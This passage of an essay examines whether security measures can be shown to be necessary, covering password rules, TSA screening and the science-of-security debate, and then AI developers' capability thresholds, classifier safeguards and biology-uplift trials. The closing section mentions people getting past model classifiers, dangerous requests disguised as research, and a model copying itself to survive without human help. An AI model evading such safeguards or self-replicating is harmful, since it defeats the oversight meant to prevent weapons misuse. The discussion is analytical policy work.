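Another possible reply is that few plots are known because security deters attackers, as it may have done at the bank with the clean log. Deterrence would then have to explain the absence of well over a thousand attacks a year, yet police and prosecutors in the United States uncovered only some dozens of Islamist plots in the decade after 2001, many of them by amateurs. A third reply is that terrorism does harm beyond deaths and damaged buildings, such as fear and rash wars. People can argue for a higher L on these grounds, but they should say how much higher.

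Break-even analysis makes the defender of a budget commit to a number that others can judge, though it can't show that the spending was unnecessary. It also lets people rank measures, which Herley thought impossible as long as people justified them with untestable claims. In a 2008 study of aviation security, Stewart and Mueller estimated that reinforced cockpit doors cost $800,000 for each life saved, and armed air marshals $180 million. These estimates depend on their judgement that the doors removed ten times as much of the risk as the marshals did. But the marshals also cost over 20 times as much, about $900 million a year against $40 million, so the doors would be much better value even if the two were equally effective.

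### Officers who watched for suspicious behaviour

Asking for evidence that a measure works does not ensure that anyone will act on the answer. In the 2000s, the TSA began training officers to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception, and to send those who showed enough of these signs for extra screening. By 2012 it had about 3,000 such officers at 176 airports. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in November 2013 that the programme had cost about $900 million since 2007, and that the available evidence did not show that officers could use these signs to identify dangerous passengers.

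The GAO relied partly on four reviews of more than 400 studies of deception, which found that people judging from behaviour whether someone is lying do no better, or only slightly better, than chance. It also examined the government's 2011 test, in which officers using the list of signs had found "high-risk" passengers about nine times as often as random selection did. High-risk passengers were those who had forged documents or forbidden items, or whom the police arrested. The GAO considered the data unreliable. Even with perfect data, the test would have shown only that the officers could find people with something to hide, and a terrorist might or might not show the same signs as a passenger with a forged passport.

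It recommended that the TSA limit the programme's funding until it had scientific evidence. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs the TSA, refused. It said laboratory research on lying was a poor guide to what officers do at airports, and it stood by its own test. John Pistole, then the head of the TSA, defended the programme before Congress as one layer of security among several. The department's objection to laboratory research is fair, because a student who tells a harmless lie in an experiment has much less to fear than someone carrying a bomb. But the objection didn't show that the method worked at airports, and the department needed evidence that it did.

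The GAO asked the agency to justify the money rather than trying to prove that the officers were unnecessary, which would have been hopeless. Herley observed that unfalsifiable claims tend to reverse the burden of proof, so that people assume a measure works until somebody shows that it doesn't, which nobody can do. The GAO's recommendation put the burden back on the agency. This is probably the simplest remedy for the accumulation of measures, but it works only if the auditor can also stop the payments.

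In 2017 the GAO examined the subject again and found no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs on the TSA's revised list. By then the TSA had merged the specialised officers into its general workforce, because Congress had told it to use them for ordinary screening after long airport queues in the spring of 2016. The GAO's criticism must have made the programme easier to cut, but a shortage of people to search bags seems to have ended the separate job.

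### Periodic password changes

The rule that people must change their passwords every few months is a harder test of Herley's argument. He discussed it in 2016 as a typical unsupported recommendation. Nobody seems sure where it came from. In his slides, Herley quotes a guess by the computer scientist Eugene Spafford that some US defence contractors had once estimated the time their mainframe would take to try all possible passwords at several months. A password changed more often than that would, on average, be replaced before a guesser reached it.

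The modern justification is that if a thief has stolen a password without anyone noticing, the next change locks him out. This claim has a stated condition, and in 2010 Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested it. They obtained password records for more than 10,000 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which had required users to change their passwords every three months. The records held 4 to 15 successive hashed passwords for each account. The researchers recovered about 60% of the passwords, then wrote a program that tried to guess a user's next password from an old one by making small changes, such as raising a number by one or replacing a letter with a symbol.

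Changing a password often failed to keep out a thief who knew the old one. For 17% of the accounts, the program found the new password in fewer than five guesses, which a thief could try on an ordinary login page. If he also had the file of hashes, he could find the new password for 41% of the accounts within three seconds each, on a computer of the time.

In the other 59% of cases, the password change would have kept the thief out for at least a few seconds, and possibly for good. The experiment therefore refuted the claim that a change reliably locks a thief out, but not the weaker claim that it sometimes helps. In 2017, NIST told organisations that they should not require periodic changes, because people pick weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them, and then make predictable alterations. Organisations must still force a change when there is evidence that someone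 has stolen the password. NIST's 2025 guidelines strengthened "should not" to "shall not".

NIST dropped the rule requiring regular password changes for several reasons. An experiment had cast doubt on how the rule was supposed to protect accounts, the rule did some harm, and changing passwords after a known theft served part of the same purpose. Evidence about outcomes played almost no role, because no comparison of thefts at organisations with and without the rule had settled whether it worked. The closest evidence concerns the related rules on mixing letters, digits and symbols, which NIST dropped at the same time. Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot wrote that companies with strict rules of this kind "appear to suffer the same fate" as companies without them.

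Experts had lost interest in frequent password changes well before NIST acted. In the 2014 survey, 2% of them named changing passwords among their three most important precautions, compared with 21% of 294 ordinary users. NIST changed its advice only seven years after the experiment, and took another eight to prohibit the rule. Version 4 of the payment card industry's security standard still lets companies rely on a change every 90 days where a password is the only check. A company that has to satisfy the card industry may therefore keep the rule despite NIST's prohibition.

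### Shoes at airport security

In December 2001, a passenger named Richard Reid tried to light explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami. Other passengers and the crew overpowered him. In August 2006, the TSA began requiring nearly all passengers at US airports to take off their shoes for X-ray. The requirement is a clear example of a measure justified by an attack, even though the attack failed.

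The rule lasted almost 19 years. On 8 July 2025, Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, announced that passengers could keep their shoes on. She said that screening technology had improved greatly and that airports now had several layers of security, and she promised shorter waits. She did not say that shoe bombs had never been a danger or that the rule had never prevented one.

By then she could have cited some evidence. Since 2011, a scheme called PreCheck had let travellers who passed a background check keep their shoes on, and the TSA had also exempted young children and people over 75. None of them bombed a plane, but the agency had exempted them because it thought them unlikely to try, so their record is little evidence about everyone else. Many European airports never made all passengers remove their shoes, which is a more informative comparison. It is still weak, because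 shoe bombs are so rare that two decades without one were likely with or without the rule.

The cost was easier to see. If 500 million passengers a year each lost 30 seconds, they lost about 4.2 million hours in total, worth about $83 million at the $20 an hour used for the bank's customers. If a destroyed airliner would cost $2 billion, the rule needed about a 4% chance each year of preventing one to break even. No one knows whether it had that chance, but an official could have asked the question in 2007.

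The official reason for dropping the rule was that better scanners now do the job of X-raying shoes. People outside the government can't easily check this, since the TSA keeps its detection rates secret. If this is true, it is the kind of case that a reader called C described on Schneier's blog, in which a new system makes an old measure redundant. A defender of the old rule can still say that someone will one day get a bomb through in a shoe, but that argument no longer persuades the people who run the airports.

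### Whether anything was argued out

Herley's proof still holds, since nobody has refuted the claim that periodic password changes or shoe checks were necessary. But his summary of the consequences, that "no possible observation argues one out", went further than the proof. It is correct if it means that no observation can logically compel people to give up a measure, but as a prediction about what people will do, it was wrong within about a year of publication.

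People rarely keep a rule without some explanation of how it helps, even if nobody has disproved it, and observation can weaken that explanation. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter showed that the new password was often easy to work out from the old one. This removed much of the reason for requiring password changes, even though it didn't show that any password was safe. Herley's remedy would lead us to expect this, because somebody can test whether a new password locks out a thief who has the old one. The shoe rule had no comparable public test, and it ended when officials said they had something better.

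The ratchet is therefore a strong tendency rather than a law. In the earlier arithmetic, the chance of removal is small but above zero, and it varies between measures. Mandatory password changes and removing shoes at airport checkpoints annoyed millions of people, who complained for years. A requirement to keep a certain log for seven years, or to have a second manager sign a form, may be just as useless, but it annoys only the few employees who deal with it, so it is less likely to be tested or publicly abolished.

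## The dispute over whether security can be a science

In 2010 the US Defense Department complained that when it changed its computer systems, it had difficulty telling whether they were "more secure now or less secure", let alone by how much. It asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, whether security could become a science. JASON's *Science of Cyber-Security* (2010) contains the complaint and the group's answers.

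JASON replied that a science of security already existed but was underdeveloped, especially in how researchers reported their experiments. The group thought medicine was a closer comparison than physics, because people built the computers and attackers keep changing their methods, so there are no laws of nature to find. Doctors have no unit for measuring health, yet medicine has improved it enormously. JASON recommended experiments that others could repeat, and reviews like those of the Cochrane Library, which assess the medical evidence on a particular question. It also remarked that people who propose a security improvement are always enthusiastic about it, although most improvements help in some situations and do nothing in others that sound similar.

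The NSA had begun asking the same question two years earlier. Pavlovic and Seidel (2025), in *Security Science (SecSci)*, recall that a member of the agency's science board reportedly asked why protecting communications rested on a science, while in computer security everyone competed to hire more hackers. The agency helped to pay for a workshop in 2008, and later for research groups at four universities, a series of conferences and a best-paper prize. It defined security science as "a body of knowledge containing laws, axioms and provable theories". A 2011 US government research plan set a goal of developing a body of such laws, applicable to real systems, within ten years. That deadline has passed, and no such laws seem to have appeared.

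*Practicing a Science of Security* (Spring, Moore and Pym, 2017) describes both the American approach and a more practical British one. In 2012 a British research council, a government department and the intelligence agency GCHQ funded a Research Institute in Science of Cyber Security. Its stated aim was to base security on evidence rather than established practice, as had happened in medicine. It set out to collect evidence on how much risk a measure removes and what resources it uses, including people's working time. The bank's manager wants to know much the same about her 15-character rule.

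### Laws and numbers

Fred Schneider, who had asked for systems that withstand all possible attacks, was among the experts who briefed JASON. He wanted engineers to build systems whose security follows from first principles, and he thought cryptography came close to the science he had in mind. A law in such a science might state that a certain class of defence stops a certain class of attack on any system that meets certain conditions. Since people would deduce such laws rather than observe them, Schneider proposed widening the definition of science to include deduced statements. He argued that this would let computer science count as a science without taking anything away from the natural sciences.

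The cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk argued for proofs over data because no measurement can establish that an attack is infeasible. If experts attack a cipher for a year and fail, they have shown only that their own attacks failed. He concluded that the only way to establish infeasibility is to build a mathematical model and reason about the model.

Other researchers tried to measure security, which also proved hard. Vilhelm Verendel reviewed their attempts in 2009 and found little evidence that numbers can represent security correctly. The researchers had seldom checked their measurements against data from real systems and had borrowed many assumptions from other fields. In 2011 Salvatore Stolfo, Steven Bellovin and David Evans described many of the difficulties in a magazine column, but also suggested ways measurement could help.

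A widely used password score, which gave a rough estimate of how unpredictable a password is, illustrates Verendel's complaint. In 2010 Matt Weir and colleagues attacked large sets of leaked passwords and found that the score poorly predicted how well a password resisted guessing. A bank could therefore have raised its average score for years without making its customers' passwords much harder to guess.

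JASON raised a more general objection, concluding that nobody can definitively measure how secure a system is. An organisation can count successful attacks, time its recovery from them, or record how many of its computers have the latest updates, but none of these figures reflects attacks that nobody has thought of yet. JASON's conclusion, reached six years before Herley published his proof, is close to his premise that nobody can observe that something will stay safe. It rules out a single number for security, but an organisation can still count thefts per thousand accounts, because that count only describes what happened last year.

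### What Herley and van Oorschot found missing

By 2017 the campaign for a science of security was almost ten years old, and Herley and van Oorschot saw no sign that the work done under its name was more scientific than other security research. They thought the call for "more science" was too vague to change anyone's behaviour. If a call for science excludes nothing, every researcher can assume that it describes what they are already doing. Dan Geer, a judge of the NSA's prize, had admitted that the judges disagreed a good deal about what a science of security was.

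Their main complaint was that researchers confuse what they have deduced with what they have observed. The cryptographer Victor Shoup, for example, wrote that a security proof rules out all shortcuts, even those nobody has imagined. But a proof applies only to a mathematical model of the system that people actually attack. Researchers had proved that a variant of SSH, a common method of logging in to distant computers, was secure. Others then broke it by sending it small pieces of encrypted text and watching how it reported errors, which revealed a little of the message each time. The proof had treated all errors as alike. In one extreme case, the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes put the recommended settings into a published proof and found that it guaranteed only that an attack would take more than a tiny fraction of a second.

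Krawczyk was therefore right that measurement can't show a real system to be safe from attack, but a proof can't show it either.

Herley and van Oorschot also found assumptions that hardly anyone had tested. In 1979 Robert Morris and Ken Thompson noticed that people were choosing English words as passwords. They recommended adding capitals, digits and symbols, assuming that people would then choose something close to random. Their recommendation to store passwords only as hashes was good advice, but it made it difficult to see what people were choosing. For about three decades security experts pressed people to follow the rule about symbols, and almost nobody checked whether it worked. Studies published in 2012 and 2013, one of them based on 70 million Yahoo passwords, found that the rule didn't have the predicted effect.

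In other studies, researchers measured obedience and assumed it was good for people. Some counted a browser warning as effective if users turned back when they saw it, without asking how often turning back prevented harm. Papers that demonstrate a new attack have a related weakness. They show that the attack is possible, but the researchers often don't say who should defend against it or in what circumstances. Readers infer that they should, so a head of security who reads many of these papers can keep finding reasons to add rules.

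The survey repeats Herley's point that many measures rest on claims that are either unfalsifiable or circular. One of its examples is the common claim that antivirus software is necessary for security, which Herley and van Oorschot called incorrect because other defences may be as good or better. This goes slightly too far. By their own argument, nobody can observe that a particular computer will stay safe without the software, so they could conclude only that the claim is unsupported, not that it is false.

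Herley and van Oorschot recommended that researchers separate deduced claims from observed ones, write down their assumptions, justify measures by their outcomes, and try harder to refute their own beliefs. They cited the experiment on forced password changes by Zhang, Monrose and Reiter as one example to follow. They also warned against imitating physics or cryptography, whose methods suit few other parts of security.

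Most researchers would probably agree with all this but not change how they work. The organisers of one workshop tried for three years to make authors state their hypotheses explicitly. This had almost no effect, because enforcing it would have meant rejecting too many papers to hold the workshop. Herley and van Oorschot suggested that standard wording might help, and pointed out that the journal *Nature* requires every abstract to include a sentence beginning "Here we show that".

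### The reply by Spring, Moore and Pym

Spring and colleagues accepted many of these recommendations but thought the philosophy behind them was about fifty years out of date. They traced it to logical empiricism, a movement that began in Vienna between the world wars and tried to base science on logic and observation. By 1970, they wrote, criticism had changed the movement beyond recognition. They treated Popper's falsifiability as a more modest version of the same project, although Popper criticized the Vienna group.

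Spring and colleagues had two main objections to falsification. The first came from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, who argued in 1962 that scientists work from model examples of successful research rather than by testing logical sentences. The second was that Popper had little to say about how to design a reliable observation or which concepts to use, questions they considered more useful to a working researcher than whether a claim is falsifiable. They added that evidence can refute a statement conclusively only if the statement is logically precise, and many useful statements in biology and sociology are not.

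They then went through five common reasons for denying that security is a science.

| Complaint | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Researchers can't do proper experiments | Meteorologists don't create hurricanes, and palaeontologists don't cause extinctions |
| Nobody can reproduce the results | "Reproduce" has at least eight meanings, and no science manages all of them at once |
| Security has no laws of nature | Biologists explain things by mechanisms and rarely need laws |
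| The field has no common language | Theoretical and experimental physicists have different jargons too, and translate when they meet |
| It is only engineering | Engineers need general knowledge to build with, and somebody has to produce it |

In their view, a science needs *structured observation*, which includes experiments but also interviews, case studies and records of past events. Research on passwords already has all of these. One researcher interviewed people about why they chose their passwords, and found that everyone thought good passwords were important but few could explain why. A study of 49 students found that they often reused passwords, and a later analysis of hundreds of thousands of leaked passwords found the same. In another study, which Herley co-authored, people in a laboratory chose better passwords when a meter showed them how strong their choice was. When the researchers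 repeated the test outside the laboratory, with accounts that mattered little to the users, the meter made no visible difference.

Spring and colleagues also answered the worry that computers change too fast for results to last. An analyst can run a malicious program on an isolated machine, see which internet addresses it contacts, and have them blocked within 15 minutes. The finding may be useless a month later, but it took very little effort. They counted this as a small experiment, and saw no reason for science to be as slow as the approval of a new drug.

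Spring and colleagues wanted researchers to look for *mechanisms* instead of laws. A mechanism is a set of parts whose activities and interactions produce the thing to be explained. One example is the chain of steps from a stolen password file to an emptied bank account. Someone who knows the steps can intervene at one of them and see whether the thefts stop. Spring and colleagues thought people should establish causes this way.

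In a summary of the reply on the blog Bentham's Gaze, Spring wrote that the five complaints amount to saying that security isn't physics, which is much less damaging than saying it isn't a science. This seems right, and the field can probably keep calling itself a science. A more serious part of Herley and van Oorschot's criticism is that security experts promoted a rule about symbols for some thirty years and hardly checked it. That was a mistake whether or not Popper was right about science.

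### Whether the reply reaches claims of necessity

Spring and colleagues listed the charge of relying on unfalsifiable claims among the criticisms that depend on outdated philosophy. They did not discuss the argument that no observation can refute a claim of necessity, and their reply does not refute that argument. Even if falsifiability has nothing to do with being scientific, and the head of security's claim about long passwords counts as science, the manager still can't know that no thief will ever guess a particular short password.

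Meteorologists and palaeontologists, their own examples, work without controlled experiments, but they still make claims that evidence could count against. Meteorologists can't create a hurricane, but if they forecast that one will reach Miami on Tuesday, we can check by Wednesday whether they were right. Palaeontologists can't repeat the extinction of the dinosaurs, but if an asteroid caused it, rocks of the right age should contain traces of the impact that people can look for. The head of security's claim is more like a forecast that every town without a sea wall will be hit by a hurricane some day, which can't be proved wrong because it sets no deadline.

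Philosophers have raised more technical objections to falsification, some of which Herley and van Oorschot set out in an appendix. The best known is that nobody can test a claim entirely on its own. Every test relies on other assumptions, such as that the instruments work, so someone defending the claim can always blame a failed test on one of those. This weakens Herley's contrast between sufficient and necessary measures, because it makes claims of sufficiency harder to refute than the proof suggests. If a thief gets into an account protected by a 15-character password, for example, the head of security can insist that the customer must have told someone the password. But the objection doesn't help the manager, because it only makes refutation harder, and she already had no way to refute the claim of necessity.

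Another objection is that people can attach an untestable claim to a testable one. "All ravens are black and the Loch Ness monster exists" is falsifiable, because a white raven would refute it, but looking at ravens does not test whether the monster exists. The claim that long passwords are necessary and sufficient has the same structure. If a thief guesses "passwordpassword", the combined claim is false because a long password was not sufficient, but the guess does not test whether long passwords are necessary.

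Critics also complained that Popper explained when to reject a claim but said little about when to rely on one. The philosopher Deborah Mayo proposed trusting claims that have passed a *severe test*, meaning a test they would probably have failed if they were false. By this standard, a break-in at an account with a short password is weak evidence that long passwords are necessary. Thieves would guess some short passwords even if most were always safe, so the claim would have passed this test whether or not it was true.

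The advice to look for mechanisms is more useful to the manager. JASON recalled that banks once had bulletproof glass, armed guards and sometimes locked doors, and that most of these measures are gone. Banks took steps such as keeping less cash in small branches, and most of the robbers went elsewhere. Anyone who understood that robbers came for the cash could see that there was more than one way to stop them, even though nobody had observed that the guards were unnecessary.

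The manager can reason about passwords in the same way. If long passwords matter mainly after someone steals the file of hashes, a second login check might stop the same thief at a later step. This makes it much harder to believe that every customer needs a long password, and it gives her something to test. It doesn't refute the claim, since a thief may some day get past the second check too. Spring and colleagues would probably say that reasoning like this is how scientists usually decide what to believe, and that she shouldn't have expected a refutation.

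### Claims with a lifetime

In *Towards a Science of Trust*, Pavlovic (2015) accepted Popper's view that experiments can disprove a theory but never finally prove it, and compared tests of a system to such experiments. He concluded that every security claim has a limited lifetime. Cryptographers have long accepted this about keys, which they expect to replace.

He and Seidel later described what had led to this view. Expert committees would examine a method of secure communication for years, agree that it was safe and publish it as a standard, and then someone would break it once people began to use it. In most cases the proof and the attack were both logically sound, but the proof had left out whatever the attacker exploited. Pavlovic and Seidel therefore suggested treating a security claim as a scientific theory rather than a theorem, to be used until an attack refutes it and then replaced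 with a better one. Böhme's advice to keep looking for attacks that work, and to repair both the system and the method after each one, turns this idea into a routine. The seL4 kernel went through one round of this routine when Spectre exposed a goal that its developers had left out.

This works well for claims that a measure is sufficient. The first Unix systems allowed passwords of up to eight characters, which gave about 2⁵³ possibilities and seemed plenty at the time. JASON calculated that by 2010 a single processor core could try about 2²⁵ guesses a second. With 1,000 cores, trying every password would take:

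2⁵³ / (2²⁵ × 1,000) ≈ 268,000 seconds, or about three days

The claim that eight characters were enough had expired, and anyone with access to enough computers could demonstrate it.

Morris and Thompson's advice to use symbols in passwords dates from the same period, but no attack could refute it. When a thief guessed a password without symbols, this seemed to confirm that people needed them, while guessing one with symbols showed only that symbols weren't enough. Faster computers made both kinds of break-in more common without producing a counterexample. NIST dropped the rule in 2017, after researchers had looked at what people actually typed.

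Pavlovic's principle that every system will be broken eventually also causes trouble if taken literally. It implies that nothing is secure in Herley's sense, so the set Y of secure things is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so every measure counts as necessary, even a useless one. No observation could refute the principle, because a system that is still unbroken could be broken later. The principle is good advice for system designers, because it gives them a reason to plan for repairs, but it can't help anyone decide which rules to keep.

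Cryptographers avoid this problem by putting a date on their keys, and the head of security could do the same with his claims. He might say that passwords of 15 characters will withstand guessing until 2035, and a thief could disprove this by guessing one before then. Pavlovic and Seidel ask for claims of this kind. If he dated the claim of necessity in the same way, a single old account that reached 2035 without a break-in would refute it.

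## Whether an AI model needs its safeguards

AI developers also attach conditions to their safety rules, but the condition is a model's ability rather than a date. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US foreign-policy institute, calls these rules *if-then commitments*. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer will hold it back until stated safeguards are in place. The primer's main example is a model whose advice could give a novice a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to ensure that determined users can't get that advice from the model, and that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain its weights.

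The level of ability that triggers the safeguards is called a *capability threshold*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. By March 2026 another 11 companies had adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis from the research group GovAI. These policies appeal partly because people can agree on a commitment without agreeing about the danger. The safeguards are required only if a model reaches the threshold, so someone who thinks that will never happen is agreeing to little more than some tests.

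People can test whether a model has the ability, at least in principle. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes an ideal experiment in which determined people without expertise try to make the weapon with the model's help and a control group tries without it. Nobody could run that experiment, but researchers can replace the weapon with something harmless that is about as difficult to make. But a model that fails a test might pass if somebody prompted it differently or gave it better tools, so it is easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Developers can leave a margin for this by adding the safeguards when a model comes near the threshold.

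People can also test whether a safeguard is sufficient. It isn't if somebody gets past it, and testers have done this with many models.

Herley's argument applies to the word "must" in the claim that capable models must have a safeguard. Taken strictly, the claim means that every capable model without the safeguard will some day help somebody cause a catastrophe. To refute it, someone would have to observe that nobody will ever misuse a particular model without the safeguard, which is impossible. Few developers would defend the strict claim. Developers probably mean that the risk without the safeguard is too high, which is an improvement claim plus a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The argument from stakes may well support this weaker claim, but a count of catastrophes can't, since there haven't been any.

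### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Some of them are *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make a biological weapon. Others protect the model's weights from theft, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold them, which makes a file that large slow to copy. A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

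Anthropic didn't know whether Opus 4 had passed this threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, and that some outside testers found it unlike any model they had tried before. Anthropic therefore "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that had not come close to the threshold, with the older, weaker safeguards.

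"Need" here means only that a model has passed the threshold. This definition, much like the bank's definition of a secure password as one with more than six characters, makes the claim testable. It doesn't establish whether a model that has passed the threshold would ever do harm without its classifiers.

Anthropic also named a finding that could lead it to withdraw the safeguards, which few defenders of passwords or airport checks ever did. It wrote in its announcement that it "may remove or adjust" them if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold, which is based on what the model can do. Anthropic did not offer to remove the safeguards after a year without an attack. That seems right, because the safeguards would have been on during that year, so the lack of attacks wouldn't show whether the model needed them.

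The bank could at least look at its log of failed login attempts. Anthropic can similarly look at the requests its classifiers block, but these are harder to interpret. A long series of wrong passwords usually means someone is guessing, whereas a blocked question about a virus may well come from a student. A skilled attacker will also try to make a dangerous request look like ordinary research.

Showing that a model did not need its safeguards turned out to be hard. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold, so any doubt counted in favour of the safeguards. Nine months after the release of Opus 4, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't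 a strong argument that the risk was high either. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity" and said that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other developers and governments to act.

Better tests may reduce the number of cases in which it is unclear whether a model needs its safeguards. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in standard biology tests are no longer informative. Some hard tasks still separate stronger models from weaker ones, and recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real risks.

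Whoever runs the tests may have an interest in the result. Williams and Freund report that under Anthropic's old policy, passing one of the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause in development, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had passed one. Anthropic erred towards caution with ASL-3, which it could afford. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon followed. In August 2025, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, noted that these companies now also said their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities. Its author thought the companies' test reports had not supported their earlier assurances that their models lacked these abilities.

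### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to the ideal experiment, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks the participants worked by themselves on five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

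The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A study would need about 320 people in each group to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, according to the formula used earlier for rare attacks, corrected for more common events.

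The result is still some evidence against AI having doubled the success rate. It is about two and a half times as probable if AI made no difference as if AI doubled the rate, taking for each hypothesis the underlying rate that fits best. Someone who gave the two possibilities even odds beforehand should lower the probability of doubling to about 28%.

Other results of the trial, however, favored the AI group. In that group, 69% grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. On balance, the models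 of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little.

This result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people, some with a record of accurate forecasts and others with expertise in biosecurity or virology. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After they learned the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

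The forecasters also gave estimates for other possible results. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. By committing to an observation that would change their minds, the forecasters came close to doing what Herley asked of people who recommend a measure. Their estimate would only about double if AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, which suggests that they see obstacles to an attack that AI doesn't remove.

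The trial can't settle much about later models, partly because the AI's mistakes seem to have held people back. In one task, participants had to choose materials before assembling pieces of DNA. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 12 finished the task. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found from the notebooks that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method, although 56 had at first appeared to choose correctly. Twelve out of 29 is 41%, so manual skill may have been less of an obstacle than the first count suggested. The models had often given wrong advice, including several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

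Newer models still make other mistakes. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether AI can plan laboratory work of a similar kind. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that required a complete procedure, and 14 of the 50 tasks remained unsolved after ten attempts. Most failures were near misses that an experienced biologist would catch but a novice might not, so the results offer some reassurance about novices and much less about experts.

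Computer-based tests give more alarming results than laboratory tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The two studies are compatible, because a person can get the right answer from a model and still contaminate the cells.

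The biggest problem with trials of this kind is probably that they are slow. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. One of its organisers, writing for METR, proposed running such trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. People who wait for a trial before deciding on safeguards will usually get results for a model that its developer has already replaced.

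### Safeguards that Anthropic has loosened

Anthropic does not appear to have used the exit it described in 2025. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, it promised to keep "equally or more robust measures over time" for models that can significantly help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. This promise almost rules out weakening the measures, but it may not last long, since version 3.4 was the policy's ninth version in under three years.

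Anthropic has loosened safeguards in other ways. When it launched Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, its classifiers passed almost every biology question to a weaker model. Anthropic narrowed the classifiers on 7 August 2026, and reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that this cut the hand-offs by about 85% in its tests. Users could now ask about their symptoms or blood tests and usually get an answer from the better model. Virology and toxicology questions still went to the weaker one if the answers could help make a weapon as well as a medicine.

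Anthropic narrowed the classifiers because they were stopping so many innocent people. An absence of attacks was not its reason, and it had not found the model harmless. In the same announcement, it said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026), a news report on the change, called it "a rewrite, not a removal" and said the blocking had become a running joke.

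The shoe rule at US airports ended in much the same way, when officials said they had a better tool. Anthropic could test whether its new classifier still caught the harmful requests the old one had caught, and says it did. It didn't need to ask whether a capable model needs a classifier at all.

Anthropic dropped some requirements without any such test. The first version of the policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for ASL-3. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't call for ASL-3, and replaced the trigger with a checkpoint at which it would evaluate the model further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards. In May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to stop. It argued that the dangerous scenarios involve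 large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to result from somebody getting around the classifiers than from an employee stealing the weights.

The AI Lab Watch post expresses the suspicion that Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard in time. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Either way, a company can withdraw its claim that a safeguard is necessary whenever it likes, even though nobody else could have refuted it.

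In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each left room in their policies to do less if other developers didn't adopt comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, such as publicly admitting the change and staying more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that a safeguard on one model prevents little harm if an attacker can use another that is just as capable. As with the thieves who move to the bank next door, the attack happens elsewhere, but here that becomes a reason for the protected party to drop its protection. In February 2026 Anthropic went further. According to Williams and Freund, it dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, and turned some stronger future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. They stressed that it had not lowered any safeguard already in use.

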